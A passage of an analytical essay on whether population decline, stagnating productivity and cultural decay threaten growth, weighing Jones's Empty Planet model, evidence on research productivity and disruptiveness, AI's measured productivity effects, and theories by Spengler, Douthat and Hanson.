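With a 1 per cent decline, income covers half the distance to its final level in roughly 50 to 75 years if ideas get harder to find. (Jones prints 85 to 133 years, but his own formula gives those figures for a population decline of 0.5 per cent.)

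Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet. In the terms of this debate, it is stagnation combined with a vanishing population. Nobody in the model ever gets poorer, although the name suggests a collapse. The last generations are very small, but they are better off than anyone alive today.

Jones leaves out two things that could make the outcome worse. First, he assumes that knowledge is never lost. He notes that if it decayed at a constant rate, living standards would eventually fall. Second, he assumes that people have ideas in the course of ordinary work, but much real research is a business with fixed costs. A drug costs as much to develop for one million patients as for a hundred million, so if the population were small enough, firms might have no reason to develop it.

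### The trap

Up to this point Jones assumes the rate at which the population shrinks. In the second half of the paper he lets parents choose how many children to have. Each person divides their time between earning and raising children, and cares about consumption and having descendants. Parents ignore the chance that their child will have an idea that benefits strangers, so they have fewer children than would be best for everyone.

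Jones then imagines a planner who cares about the same things as the parents but also takes into account the ideas that additional people would produce. If the planner takes charge early enough, the population grows by 1.16 per cent a year and income per person by 0.43 per cent, for ever. Jones calls this the Expanding Cosmos. But if the planner takes charge too late, even the best plan leads to the Empty Planet.

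Delay matters because the ratio A^β/N^λ, which Jones loosely calls knowledge per person, rises as ideas accumulate and the population shrinks. The higher the ratio, the less one more person adds in proportion to the existing stock of ideas. Raising a child still takes as much time as ever, so at some point the ideas that extra children would have are no longer worth that time, and the planner starts to favour small families too. In Jones's calibration, this happens when productivity growth has slowed to about 0.1 per cent a year. Smaller families then raise the ratio further, which weakens the case for children even more.

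The planner could still order more births after that, and growth would pick up if people obeyed, but in the model doing so is no longer worth it. The trap is therefore less like a physical point of no return than it first appears.

The threshold is also a long way off. In this part of the paper, Jones assumes that the population falls by 0.5 per cent a year. If productivity growth starts at 1 per cent, the economy in his model takes about 240 years to reach the threshold. By then the population is about 30 per cent of today's and income per person has doubled. On these assumptions, a government that takes twenty years to find a family policy that works has lost little.

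The trap also depends heavily on what the planner values. In the Expanding Cosmos people spend 46 per cent of their time producing and raising children, against an eighth in the outcome that parents choose for themselves. That is a lot of time for income growth of less than half a per cent a year. Jones also tries a version in which extra descendants matter less to people as they get richer. With his usual values for the other parameters, the Expanding Cosmos then disappears, and the planner heads for the Empty Planet from the start. Jones acknowledges that the planner's choices decide who will exist, and that economists have no agreed way of counting the welfare of people who exist under one plan and not under another.

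The first half of the paper is easier to defend. If ideas come from people and the number of people keeps falling, the flow of ideas dries up, regardless of what people value. Most objections to this half concern whether something else could replace the missing people.

### What could replace the missing people

Leaving aside AI, the most promising source of more ideas is the large number of people who never get the chance to do research. Condorcet made this point in 1795, and it still holds for much of India and Africa. Jones's equations give a rough estimate of how much difference these people could make. Suppose the number of people producing ideas quadrupled overnight and then shrank by 1 per cent a year. With λ = 1 and β = 3, income would level off at about 2.4 times today's level, compared with 1.6 times without the quadrupling, and the number of researchers would take nearly 140 years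 to fall back to where it is now.

That is a large gain, and it may matter more this century than the birth rate. But it can happen only once, because the share of people who do research cannot exceed 100 per cent. Birth rates are also falling in most of the countries where the new researchers would come from.

Better education has a similar limit. Smaller families could in principle offset falling numbers by educating each generation better than the last. Jones argues that because every child starts from nothing, this could continue for ever only if the same sixteen years of school achieved more each time, by a constant percentage. He knows of no data on schooling or experience that show this. Sixteen years of school can still bring each generation up to a high level, so a country gains a lot by moving from six years to sixteen, and several populous countries have yet to do so.

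If people in cities have more ideas than people in villages, a country with a shrinking population can still produce more ideas for a while, as long as enough people move to cities. Jones accepts that this migration could delay the Empty Planet. Like the spread of research and schooling, though, it has a limit, which is reached when everyone who is going to move has moved.

Machines and buildings, unlike ideas, have to be divided among people, so a smaller population might inherit more of them per head. Economists have built models in which this makes income grow for ever, but only by assuming that capital never wears out. Jones points out that capital depreciates by 3 to 5 per cent a year or more, while populations shrink by perhaps 1 per cent. The smaller population could not maintain everything it inherited, so capital per person would settle at its usual level.

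The case for a smaller population is stronger for land and minerals, because they mostly do not wear out and fewer people would each have more of them. Jones asks whether a Robinson Crusoe with a whole planet to herself would have an extremely high income. Presumably she wouldn't, because she could work only a tiny part of it. No one proposes a population of one, though, so it is more useful to ask whether, with a few billion fewer people, those alive would gain more from having extra resources each than they would lose from having fewer ideas.

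### Ideas against resources

*The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2023) compares worlds whose populations settle at different sizes and then stay there. In its model, knowledge slowly decays, so a population of fixed size ends up spending all its research effort on preserving what it already knows. A larger population can preserve more knowledge, but it has to divide the same natural resources among more people.

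They work out the percentage by which long-run income per person rises when the population is 1 per cent larger:

(λ/β − φ_E) / (1 − φ_K)

The first term, λ/β, is the gain from extra ideas. The second, φ_E, is the share of the world's income paid to the owners of natural resources, which measures the loss from sharing those resources among more people. If λ/β is greater than φ_E, a larger population makes the world richer. Capital's share of income, φ_K, magnifies whichever effect is larger, because a richer world also builds more machines.

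Estimates of λ/β run from 0.2 to 0.5. Eden and Kuruc take φ_E to be between 0.02 and 0.08 and φ_K between 0.3 and 0.4, which puts the result between 0.17 and 0.8. The result applies to small changes in population, but if it also held for a halving, income per person would be 11 to 43 per cent lower. The range is wide, but all of it supports Simon's position.

The best thing about this argument is its use of the resource share, the part of the world's income that goes to owners of natural resources. If natural resources were holding back the economy and nothing could easily replace them, that share would be growing. In fact it is less than 5 per cent and has shown no trend over half a century in which the population doubled. It would have to rise about tenfold to reverse the argument's conclusion. This could happen if some resource became much scarcer and nobody found a substitute, and Eden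 and Kuruc don't claim that the data rule it out.

The weak point is that the resource share includes only what somebody owns and sells, so it leaves out a wetland that nobody charges for. A contributor to Cato Unbound, an online magazine of debates, grants that Ehrlich was wrong about shortages but thinks the problem now is damage. Eden and Kuruc consider a version in which healthy ecosystems make everyone more productive. Their conclusion still holds, because they assume that in the long run people take from nature only as much as grows back, however many people there are. Many environmentalists worry that people will take more. Eden and Kuruc make a good case that fewer people would not be richer for having more copper and farmland each, but they do little to settle the argument about wildlife.

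### Can anyone test the link?

A simple test is whether larger countries are richer. *Population and real GDP per capita* (2018), a post on the New Zealand economics blog Croaking Cassandra, starts by assuming that on average they aren't. If size made people richer, two countries could raise their incomes by merging, yet the number of countries has been rising for at least 70 years.

The usual reply is that ideas cross borders. The Swiss can use foreign inventions, so what matters for them is the number of people in all the countries that produce ideas. The model therefore predicts that the world will be richer when it has more people, but it doesn't predict how Switzerland will compare with India. This is a good reply, but since there is only one world to observe, it makes the theory much harder to test.

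Isolated populations are the closest thing to separate worlds in which to test the theory. The economist Michael Kremer pointed to Tasmania, where technology declined over thousands of years, and to nearby Flinders Island, where the even smaller population eventually died out. Both cases fit the theory, but small bands of people without writing are a poor guide to what would happen to four billion people with libraries. Kremer thought such losses were probably of limited importance for the world as a whole.

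Comparisons between regions give mixed results. The economist Michael Peters studied the places where German expellees settled, more or less by chance, after the Second World War, and found that a larger population raised income per person. Acemoglu and colleagues found faster productivity growth where birth rates were lower. These findings need not conflict, because a sudden arrival of adults adds workers and customers at once, while a shortage of young workers gives firms a reason to automate. But neither study measures the effect Jones describes, which depends on the world's population, because a region with few births can still use inventions made elsewhere.

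### Slower rather than poorer

Kuruc (2024), in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, questions what a smaller population would lose. A larger population has ideas sooner, but its members are also born sooner. Kuruc argues that these two effects roughly cancel, so people have much the same quality of life, only at different dates.

In Jones's equations with λ = 1, the stock of ideas at any time depends only on the total number of years people have lived by then. The ten-billionth person born from now on therefore inherits about the same knowledge whether the population is large or small, though she is born later if it is small. Halving the population would slow the growth of knowledge without making her life any worse. If λ is less than 1, she might even be slightly better off, because a smaller population duplicates less work.

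This doesn't refute Jones, because a population that shrinks for ever has a limited number of births still to come, so its income still levels off. But it means that the people who are born are no poorer than they would have been at the same place in the order of births. The loss is that the people who would have been born after them, into a richer world, never exist. Whether that is a loss at all is an ethical question on which Spears and Geruso, for example, would disagree with many environmentalists.

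Kuruc's argument is also weaker because some important things depend on calendar time. If knowledge decays each year, more of it is lost while people wait for the next idea. An asteroid would also arrive on the same date however few people were there to deflect it.

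## Whether technology and productivity have stagnated

Jones's model describes a loss of researchers that has hardly begun. Other writers think progress slowed around 1970, when the world's population was growing about as fast as it ever has. If they are right, a shortage of people can't have caused the slowdown.

### Three accounts of the slowdown

The economist Tyler Cowen named the thesis in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He argued that Americans had grown rich on low-hanging fruit: free land, clever children who had never been to school, and the many uses of a few great inventions. He thought they had used up most of these sources of growth by about 1973. Cowen expected new ones eventually, so he predicted decades of slow growth followed by a recovery at an unknown date.

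Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, is gloomier. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the inventions of 1870 to 1970 changed daily life in ways that can happen only once. Running water, for example, ended the need to carry water home in buckets, and later improvements in plumbing could not make as large a difference. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet, but has not become faster since. Computers revived growth in the mid-1990s, but he argues that the revival lasted only about ten years because they mostly changed entertainment and communication. Gordon's view is the easiest of the three to test because he forecast a specific growth rate for American output per hour, about 1.2 per cent a year from 2015 to 2040.

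The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, blames people for the stagnation. In *The End of the Future*, published in National Review on 3 October 2011, he argued that progress had fallen short of the hopes of the 1950s and 1960s in energy, transport and medicine, though not in computing. He wrote that a letter from Einstein would now get lost in the White House mail room and that the Manhattan Project would not even get started. He still held this view in 2025, when he told an interviewer that "the hippies took over", according to Commonweal, a Catholic magazine that finds him absurd. He hoped that AI would end the stagnation but feared that regulators would stop it, a fear he now expresses in religious terms.

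Of the three, only Thiel is a cultural pessimist in the strict sense. Cowen and Gordon think the easy discoveries ran out through no one's fault. If Thiel is right, heavily regulated fields should have slowed, lightly regulated ones should have kept advancing without special effort, and loosening the rules should restore growth.

In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, Cowen asked Thiel which number would show that the stagnation was over. Thiel rejected the question because he doesn't think the future is fixed and thinks it matters whether people choose to end the stagnation. That is a reasonable view of the future, but a claim that the past fifty years went badly still needs a measure.

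### Output per hour

Productivity is usually measured as output per hour of work. The table gives its growth in American business outside farming. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports the last two rates from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The earlier rates are rounded from the same official series.

| Period | Growth per year | Years to double at that rate |
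|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | about 2.8% | 25 |
| 1973–1990 | about 1.3% | 54 |
| 1990–2000 | about 2.2% | 32 |
| 2000–2007 | about 2.7% | 26 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 47 |
| Late 2019 to autumn 2026 | 2.2% | 32 |

The slowdown in productivity growth after 1973 was real and large, but it has not been continuous. Growth recovered for more than a decade around 2000, fell back, and since late 2019 has run at roughly its average since the Second World War. That is nearly double Gordon's forecast. For him to be right, productivity would now have to grow by well under 1 per cent a year until 2040. That is possible, since the boom around 2000 also looked lasting at the time and then faded.

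Recent productivity figures are uncertain. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised its estimate of productivity growth in the current period from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year, mainly because it lowered its estimate of the hours Americans worked in 2024 and 2025. It left output for those quarters unchanged. Figures for single quarters are even less reliable. The headline figure of 3.6 per cent for the third quarter of 2026 is an annualised rate, and productivity rose only 2.1 per cent over the full year. Workers' hourly pay rose about half as much, by 1.0 per cent after inflation, and labour's share of output fell to 53 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

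Output per hour is also an imperfect guide to technology, because it rises whenever firms give their workers more equipment of the same kind. Total factor productivity removes that effect. Its growth too slowed after about 1970, picked up around the turn of the century and then slowed again.

### Eighteen times the researchers

Steady growth can hide a problem if it takes more and more effort to sustain. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measure research productivity by dividing the growth rate by the effective number of researchers, then track how it changes. They calculate the effective number by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so spending on laboratory equipment counts as extra researchers.

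Computer chips are a well-known case of falling research productivity. The number of transistors that fit on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s well into the 2010s, a pattern known as Moore's law. Over that time, the number of researchers needed to achieve each doubling grew more than 18-fold. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the decline in research productivity at 6.8 per cent a year. At that pace, the industry has to double its research effort every decade to keep chips improving as fast as before.

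Bloom and colleagues find the same pattern in crops, medicine and the American economy as a whole. For the whole economy, they estimate that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has not risen. The general finding, as the blog Conversable Economist (2020) summarizes it, is that the number of researchers multiplies while productivity growth rises and falls only slightly.

Chip design is hard to reconcile with Thiel's explanation. Regulation and the counterculture have affected it about as little as any industry, and it belongs to the one field he exempts from stagnation. Yet its research productivity fell steeply, and the industry kept its pace by hiring more researchers. Regulation may well have also hurt nuclear power or drug development, but something else makes ideas harder to find, and Cowen's account fits better.

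The result depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues count percentage improvements, so going from two thousand transistors to four thousand counts as much as going from two billion to four billion. Measured instead by transistors added per researcher, productivity in chip research rose more than a hundred thousandfold over the same forty years. Both measures are valid, but percentages are the right one for asking whether incomes can keep growing at 2 per cent a year. They do not show that scientists have become less capable.

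A common reply to the pessimists is that the world has more researchers than ever. This is true, and Bloom and colleagues argue that growth has continued because rising research effort has offset falling research productivity. It is therefore a reply to people who say that progress has stopped, but not to those who worry about running out of researchers. A shrinking population could not keep doubling its research effort every ten years for long, even if it could draw on the untrained talent of poor countries.

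### Disruptive papers and patents

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, looked for a slowdown in science itself. They used an index based on who cites what. Take one paper and look at what researchers publish in the next five years. Some later papers cite it but none of its references (call their number F). Others cite it together with at least one of its references (B), and others cite only its references (R). The score is

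(F − B) / (F + B + R),

which runs from −1 to 1. If six later papers cite only the new work, two cite both and two cite only the older work, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. A high score suggests that the paper made its predecessors unnecessary. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. A paper by Kohn and Sham, which won a Nobel prize for turning existing theorems into a practical method, scores −0.22, so a low score does not mean unimportant.

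Average disruptiveness scores for papers fell from 0.36 in 1945 to zero in 2010 in the physical sciences, and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. For drug patents, the average fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010. Verbs like "produce" and "make" became less common in titles, while "improve" and "enhance" became more common. But the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant as the total grew. This resembles the finding by Bloom and colleagues that an ever larger research effort produced a steady supply of big advances.

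Park and colleagues noted that the fall was similar in every field, and thought this counted against the low-hanging-fruit explanation, since fields should run out of easy discoveries at different times. The same error in every field's data would also produce a similar fall in each.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that errors in the data drive the measured decline. If a paper is recorded with no references, nobody can cite its predecessors, so B and R are both zero and a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. They found about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with that score, which a bug in the plotting software had hidden from the original charts. They then checked a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents that the databases listed with a score of 1 and no references, and found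 that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references, which were missing from the databases.

Such errors can produce a measured decline by themselves if record-keeping improves. Suppose the true average is always 0.05, but in an early year 30 per cent of papers wrongly score 1. The measured average is then 0.34. If the share of errors later drops to 2 per cent, the measured average falls to 0.07, although the science has not changed. When Holst and colleagues removed every work with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank a good deal for patents.

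Nature took almost three years to publish their criticism, on 12 August 2026, and by then the title was limited to the claim that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. Their university, Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2026), was less cautious, quoting the lead researcher, Vincent Ginis, as saying that almost the entire decline disappears. He added that this does not show science becoming more groundbreaking.

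In the original team's defence, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) point out that the 100 papers came from a different database from the one behind their main result. Of the 48 papers that appear in both databases, 45 had their references correctly recorded in theirs. They also found that a fifth of the works they could match in the critics' data were not research. These included 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books, which have no references to record. Some great papers also have no references, including the one that introduced holography, so deleting every work with a perfect score removes real breakthroughs along with the errors.

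They then ran the critics' own statistical model, which adjusts separately for works without references. The score for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, a drop they compare to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel winner's. The headline averages had fallen by much more, 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences. The adjusted decline is therefore roughly a fifth of the original, though the comparison is rough because the two calculations differ in other ways too. A decline of that size is still worth explaining, but it would not have made the news around the world.

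A further problem with the patent data is that they leave out citations to patents granted before 1976, so older patents appear to have fewer predecessors than they had. Macher, Rutzer and Weder restored those citations in *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* (2023). According to the University of Basel's *Research has lost none of its innovative drive*, this cuts the average score for 1980 from 0.39 to 0.09, and the score then falls only to 0.04 by 2005. Adjusting for patents with no references doesn't fix the problem, because it misses patents that have lost most but not all of their references.

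Longer reference lists also distort the index. The more works a new paper cites, the more likely it is to cite an earlier paper and, incidentally, one of that paper's own sources, which lowers the earlier paper's score even if nothing else changes. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) corrected for this in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* and claimed that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015, as reported in The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*.

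Park and colleagues answer that nearly a hundred other studies have found a decline. The list in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) shows that many of those use the same index or a similar one, so they share its weaknesses. Studies based on wording or on how firms displace one another are more independent. So is the finding that disruptiveness has risen in young fields such as fetal surgery and AI, which a uniform recording error would not easily produce. Papers have probably become somewhat less disruptive, but by much less than headlines reported, and the evidence for patents is poor. Bloom and colleagues offer a better argument for stagnation because their evidence doesn't use citations.

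Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative* reports that Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin and their co-authors followed 12.5 million scientists and found that they produce less disruptive work as they age. After America ended mandatory retirement for academics in 1994, American scholars began citing older papers than their British colleagues, who still had to retire at 65. If this is right, low birth rates could slow science by raising the average age of researchers well before they reduce their number. But the finding about ageing relies on the same contested idea of disruption, and scholars who cite older papers don't necessarily have older ideas.

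### Free services and slow factories

The statistics may miss the progress. A free map on a phone adds almost nothing to measured output, but it has replaced a paper map whose sale was counted. In an essay carried by Asia Times, the economics writer Noah Smith says that he was sometimes bored as a child and now never is. He thinks the internet changed human life deeply despite modest productivity gains.

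He is surely right about the change, but that doesn't mean it explains the slowdown. If output per hour had kept growing at 2.7 per cent after 2007, it would have been about 15 per cent higher by 2019. American business outside farming then produced roughly $16 trillion a year, so the missing output comes to about $2.4 trillion, or $7,000 for every American. Free digital services can account for this only through benefits added since 2007. In a 2017 survey, the typical respondent wanted about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year, which is more than enough on paper, but people already had search engines in 2007. People would also want a great deal to give up tap water, and its full value was never included in the statistics either. Unmeasured benefits can explain the slowdown only if they have become larger relative to measured growth than they were when antibiotics and refrigerators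 were new. Gordon doubts that they have, and his argument seems the stronger one.

A stronger reply is that new technologies can take decades to raise productivity. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but American factories gained little from electricity until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explained that owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and left the belts and shafts in place. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work, which meant waiting for old buildings to wear out and for managers to learn. Similarly, computers spread through offices in the 1980s but lifted productivity only from the mid-1990s.

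Explaining weak results by a lag cannot be proved wrong unless the explanation includes a date, because any technology that has not yet raised output might still do so later. David's account of electrification is convincing because he could identify what had delayed the gains in factories.

### What AI has done to productivity so far

AI's effects on productivity are clearest in single tasks. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose firm gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved around 15 per cent more problems an hour, and beginners gained most. But in a 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on familiar code when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster. METR's follow-up in early 2026 suggested that newer tools sped programmers up,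 but METR could not measure the effect well, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. The first two studies tested systems that are now badly out of date.

Firms report much smaller gains from AI. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Bloom and others, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four rich countries. About 70 per cent of their firms used AI, but over 80 per cent reported no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years, although they expected gains in the next three. Faster workers don't always make a firm more productive. If a lawyer drafts a contract in half the time but the client still takes a week to sign it, the firm gains very little. Executives may also fail to notice a gain of one or two per cent.

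National output is even harder to interpret. American productivity has clearly picked up, and The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked a strong quarter in 2025 to heavy business investment in AI. But building data centres adds to output whether or not the people who use AI work any faster. The timing also fits AI poorly. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the start of the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release. Productivity then grew by 3.2 per cent in 2024 and 2.3 per cent in 2025, on the revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), and by 2.1 per cent in the year to autumn 2026. AI became far more capable and more widely used over those years, so growth should have been rising if AI were the main cause of the pick-up.

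AI may still have raised national output. A study of 25,000 Danish workers found that people who used chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their working time. If a third of all workers saved that much and turned all the saved time into output, national productivity would rise by 1 per cent. Spread over three years, that is a third of a percentage point a year, not much more than the Bureau of Labor Statistics added to its estimate of productivity growth in March 2026 by revising its count of hours worked.

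## Theories of social and cultural decay

Theories of decay trace falling births and slow productivity growth to one cause in the culture itself, though the two could have quite separate causes. Oswald Spengler thought that cultures grow old, Ross Douthat thinks that rich societies stagnate, and Robin Hanson thinks that a process which used to remove harmful customs has almost stopped working. All three cite low birth rates but disagree about what has gone wrong, so low birth rates alone can't show which of them is right.

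### Cultures with a life span

Spengler published *The Decline of the West* in two volumes in 1918 and 1922. He compared eight great cultures, including the Egyptian, the Chinese, the Greco-Roman and the Western, and claimed that each lasts about a thousand years. In his account, a young culture develops its own way of seeing the world, and its artists and thinkers work out the possibilities until they have used them up. The culture then hardens into what he called a civilisation, a late stage of giant cities, money, engineering and empire. He thought that the West had reached this stage around 1800, and that strongmen, whom he called Caesars, would take over from parliaments between 2000 and 2200.

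Spengler thought cultural decline was inevitable and nobody's fault. He argued that births fall because city people start to weigh the reasons for and against having children, and that a people who need reasons are already past the turning point. He expected centuries of depopulation to follow.

If Spengler was right, historians should find the same stages in every culture, in the same order and at about the same age, whatever its wealth or climate. He also made claims about his own time that are easier to check. He declared that the age of great mathematicians was over and only refinement was left. Within twenty years, Kurt Gödel had proved his incompleteness theorems, Alan Turing had defined computation, and physicists, many of them German, had created quantum mechanics. Spengler was more accurate in predicting that births would fall, although they had already been falling in Germany for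 decades when he wrote.

A bigger problem is that some cultures lasted much longer than Spengler's dates allow. Egypt kept its pharaohs for about three thousand years, and China still exists. Spengler answered that such cultures had died long before and survived only as petrified remains. But if a dead culture can carry on for two thousand years, no length of survival can count against the theory. He also did not explain why a culture should age. An animal ages because its cells and organs wear out, while a culture gets new members in every generation.

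### Rich, stuck and stable

Douthat, a columnist at The New York Times, thinks a society can decline without collapsing. In *The Decadent Society* (2020), he uses "decadence" to mean economic stagnation, institutional decay and cultural exhaustion in a rich, technologically advanced society. He finds four symptoms in the West: slow innovation (he draws on Cowen, Gordon and Thiel), low birth rates, deadlocked government and a culture that repeats itself. In his view, these symptoms reinforce one another. An older population takes fewer risks, for instance, and slower growth turns politics into a fight over how to divide existing wealth.

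A decadent society can last a long time. People with enough food, medicine and entertainment rarely revolt, and rivals with the same troubles pose little danger. Douthat thinks such a society could end in catastrophe, a renaissance or religious revival, or carry on for generations.

His diagnosis is easier to test than Spengler's because each symptom can improve or worsen separately. The results since 2020 are mixed. Births have kept falling. American productivity growth has recovered, and AI has advanced quickly, though its effect on national output is still unclear. Congress passed large infrastructure, semiconductor and climate laws in 2021 and 2022, which would not be expected of a deadlocked legislature. Repetition is the hardest of the four symptoms to measure. The ten highest-grossing films of 2019 were all sequels, remakes or comic-book adaptations, but box-office totals are better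 evidence of what studios will fund than of what people are creating.

A lasting recovery in several of the four at once would refute Douthat's diagnosis, but almost nothing could refute his forecast, which allows for collapse, revival and continued stagnation. He may be right to leave the future that open, but as a result his book does more to describe a condition than to explain it.

### Hanson's argument

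Hanson offers more of an explanation with "cultural drift", his term for values changing without enough selection to remove the harmful changes. He published an essay on it in April 2024 and, according to Overcoming Bias' *My Culture Posts*, had written more than fifty blog posts on culture by February 2025.

He starts from the idea that humans owe their success mainly to copying one another. People copy a custom with small variations, and it spreads or disappears depending on how well its followers do. This is natural selection, and it works faster than genetic selection because people inherit genes from only two parents but can copy habits from anyone.

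A farmer can try a new plough, and the neighbours will copy it if the harvest is good, but some customs bind a whole society and are hard for one person to vary. Robin Hanson's example in Nothing Human's *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift* is the trade in organs, which only Iran permits, so someone elsewhere who approves of it can't simply start trading. Selection can improve such norms only if societies differ in them and those with worse norms shrink or give way to others. Hanson compares these norms to the features that define a biological species, which cannot vary within the species.

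Hanson believes selection between groups has mattered more than selection within them. He argues that more of today's species come from small, fragmented habitats such as reefs and rivers than from large ones, and that industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few big ones. When the interviewer asked how large the biological difference was, he could say only that it was "substantial". His argument depends heavily on this step, and firms are an imperfect guide to civilisations, since thousands of firms fail every year.

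Selection can keep shared norms in good order only if it works faster than the norms and the surrounding world change. Hanson compares this to steering a car, which is easy on a straight road at low speed and impossible on a winding road at high speed in fog. In *Our Big Oops*, on Overcoming Bias, and in the interview, he argues that all four conditions for good steering have worsened since about 1700.

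| | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with perhaps a thousand people | One or two hundred national cultures, whose elites share a single outlook |
| Selection | War, famine and disease finished off communities with harmful customs | Cultures hardly ever die, and differences in birth rates do most of the selecting |
| Change in the surrounding world | Population doubled in roughly a thousand years | The economy doubles in less than twenty years |
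| Change from within | People tried to live as their parents had | Activists and youth movements try to change norms |

The last row is the least familiar. Hanson dates the change to around 1900, when artists and intellectuals began to prize novelty and high schools brought teenagers together for long enough to form their own culture. He objects to how youth movements choose their causes, not to the movements themselves. In his view, their reasons have little to do with whether a society will last, so their effects are close to random from an evolutionary point of view.

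A doubling time of twenty years is too short for much of the period. Between 1870 and 1950, world output took about 35 years to double. That is still roughly thirty times faster than doubling every thousand years, so the correction makes little difference to the argument.

A rough calculation shows why he thinks birth rates select slowly. If one group shrinks relative to another at a rate of *s* a year, its share of their combined population falls from 90 to 10 per cent in (ln 81)/*s* years. A poor community that lost 5 per cent a year to its neighbours would shrink this much in about 90 years. If one group has 1.5 children per woman and the other 2.1, with generations of 30 years, *s* is about 1.1 per cent and the change takes about 390 years, provided nobody switches groups.

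*I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, published on Overcoming Bias, argues that copying others works well when people can see what succeeds, as with fishing, and are free to try something different. Copying would also do little harm if norms stayed as they were, because earlier generations had tested them, or if people changed them mainly through good reasoning. Its concern is the case in which results are hard to judge, society punishes dissenters, norms change fast, and people mostly use reason to justify the changes afterwards. The post can therefore hold that technology and business are doing better than ever while values decay.

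Norms may drift at random, or they may slide back towards the forager habits that farming societies had moved away from. Hanson thinks the second process explains why people now have more leisure, travel, democracy and promiscuity, and less war, religion and fertility.

His rough forecast is a decline like Rome's, in which population falls first, then the economy, then innovation. Tolerance also declines, because in his view societies became liberal partly to keep up with successful liberal rivals. Insular groups with large families, such as the Amish and Haredi (strictly Orthodox) Jews, eventually come to dominate the world, grow rich, form a global culture of their own and start to drift in turn. He defended this forecast on Overcoming Bias as a naive projection that was not very likely, but more likely than any other specific scenario. Every specific scenario for the next three centuries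 is improbable, so his claim is modest.

He points out that Christians took over the Roman Empire by doubling about every twenty years for three centuries. The arithmetic works, since fifteen doublings turn 1,000 people into about 33 million. But the sociologist Rodney Stark, who estimated a similar growth rate, thought most of the growth came from conversion, whereas very few outsiders become Amish. The Christian example also suggests that one culture can replace another by winning converts, without waiting to outnumber it through births.

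### Why he starts from fertility

Hanson treats low fertility as the clearest case of cultural drift because healthy species don't shrink in times of plenty, peace and health, as he writes in *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* (Overcoming Bias). People can dispute whether a new norm is harmful, but one that leaves its followers with too few descendants has clearly failed in evolutionary terms.

Hanson developed his theory of cultural drift after noticing that half a dozen cultural trends all seemed to lower births. He wanted to know why they had the same effect. Because he designed the theory to explain fertility, fertility can't serve as an independent test of it.

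The same post lists nine ways in which once-useful habits might now backfire, any of which could lower births without cultural drift. For example, pensions replace children as security in old age, and crowded cities make the world seem overpopulated. Hanson also claims that a healthier culture would correct such habits sooner. To estimate how much sooner, he asked five AI language models. Their median estimate was a factor of about 5.5, so a correction that once took 50 years would now take 275. These estimates are not evidence for either side, because a reader of Overcoming Bias gave a chatbot the opposite premise and got the answer that a society can now change what it admires 5 to 20 times faster than before.

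The main alternative to cultural drift as an explanation for falling births is economic. One commenter on the maladaptive-culture post supported it by pointing out that Japan did not cut its birth rate to copy the West. But a purely economic account has difficulty explaining the Haredim, who have more than six children per woman in Israel, a rich country where secular Jews have about two. Norms must therefore matter a great deal, though this does not show that they drifted. Births have also fallen in South Korea, Iran and Colombia, which Hanson attributes to a global elite culture and an economist would attribute to similar wages and cities. Countries with little exposure to that elite would help to separate the two accounts. North Korea is one such country, and its fertility is probably below replacement as well, which counts against Hanson, though its statistics are poor.

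### Is cultural evolution broken?

*Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* contends that if the Amish replace liberal Westerners, selection will be working as it normally does, because a culture that reproduces itself will have displaced one that doesn't. Hanson asks people to look at their culture from outside, but the losses he fears, such as less innovation and liberty, are losses by the standards of his own culture.

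Hanson agreed in a reply under the essay, saying that people who liked Roman culture should have wanted to prevent its replacement and that the outside view is meant to show them the threat. He has since written on Overcoming Bias that he aims to save cherished parts of today's culture from the civilisations that come next. This aim is reasonable, but it rests on a more modest argument than the one he began with. People who value open inquiry can worry that too few children will grow up with it even if humanity's evolution has not broken down.

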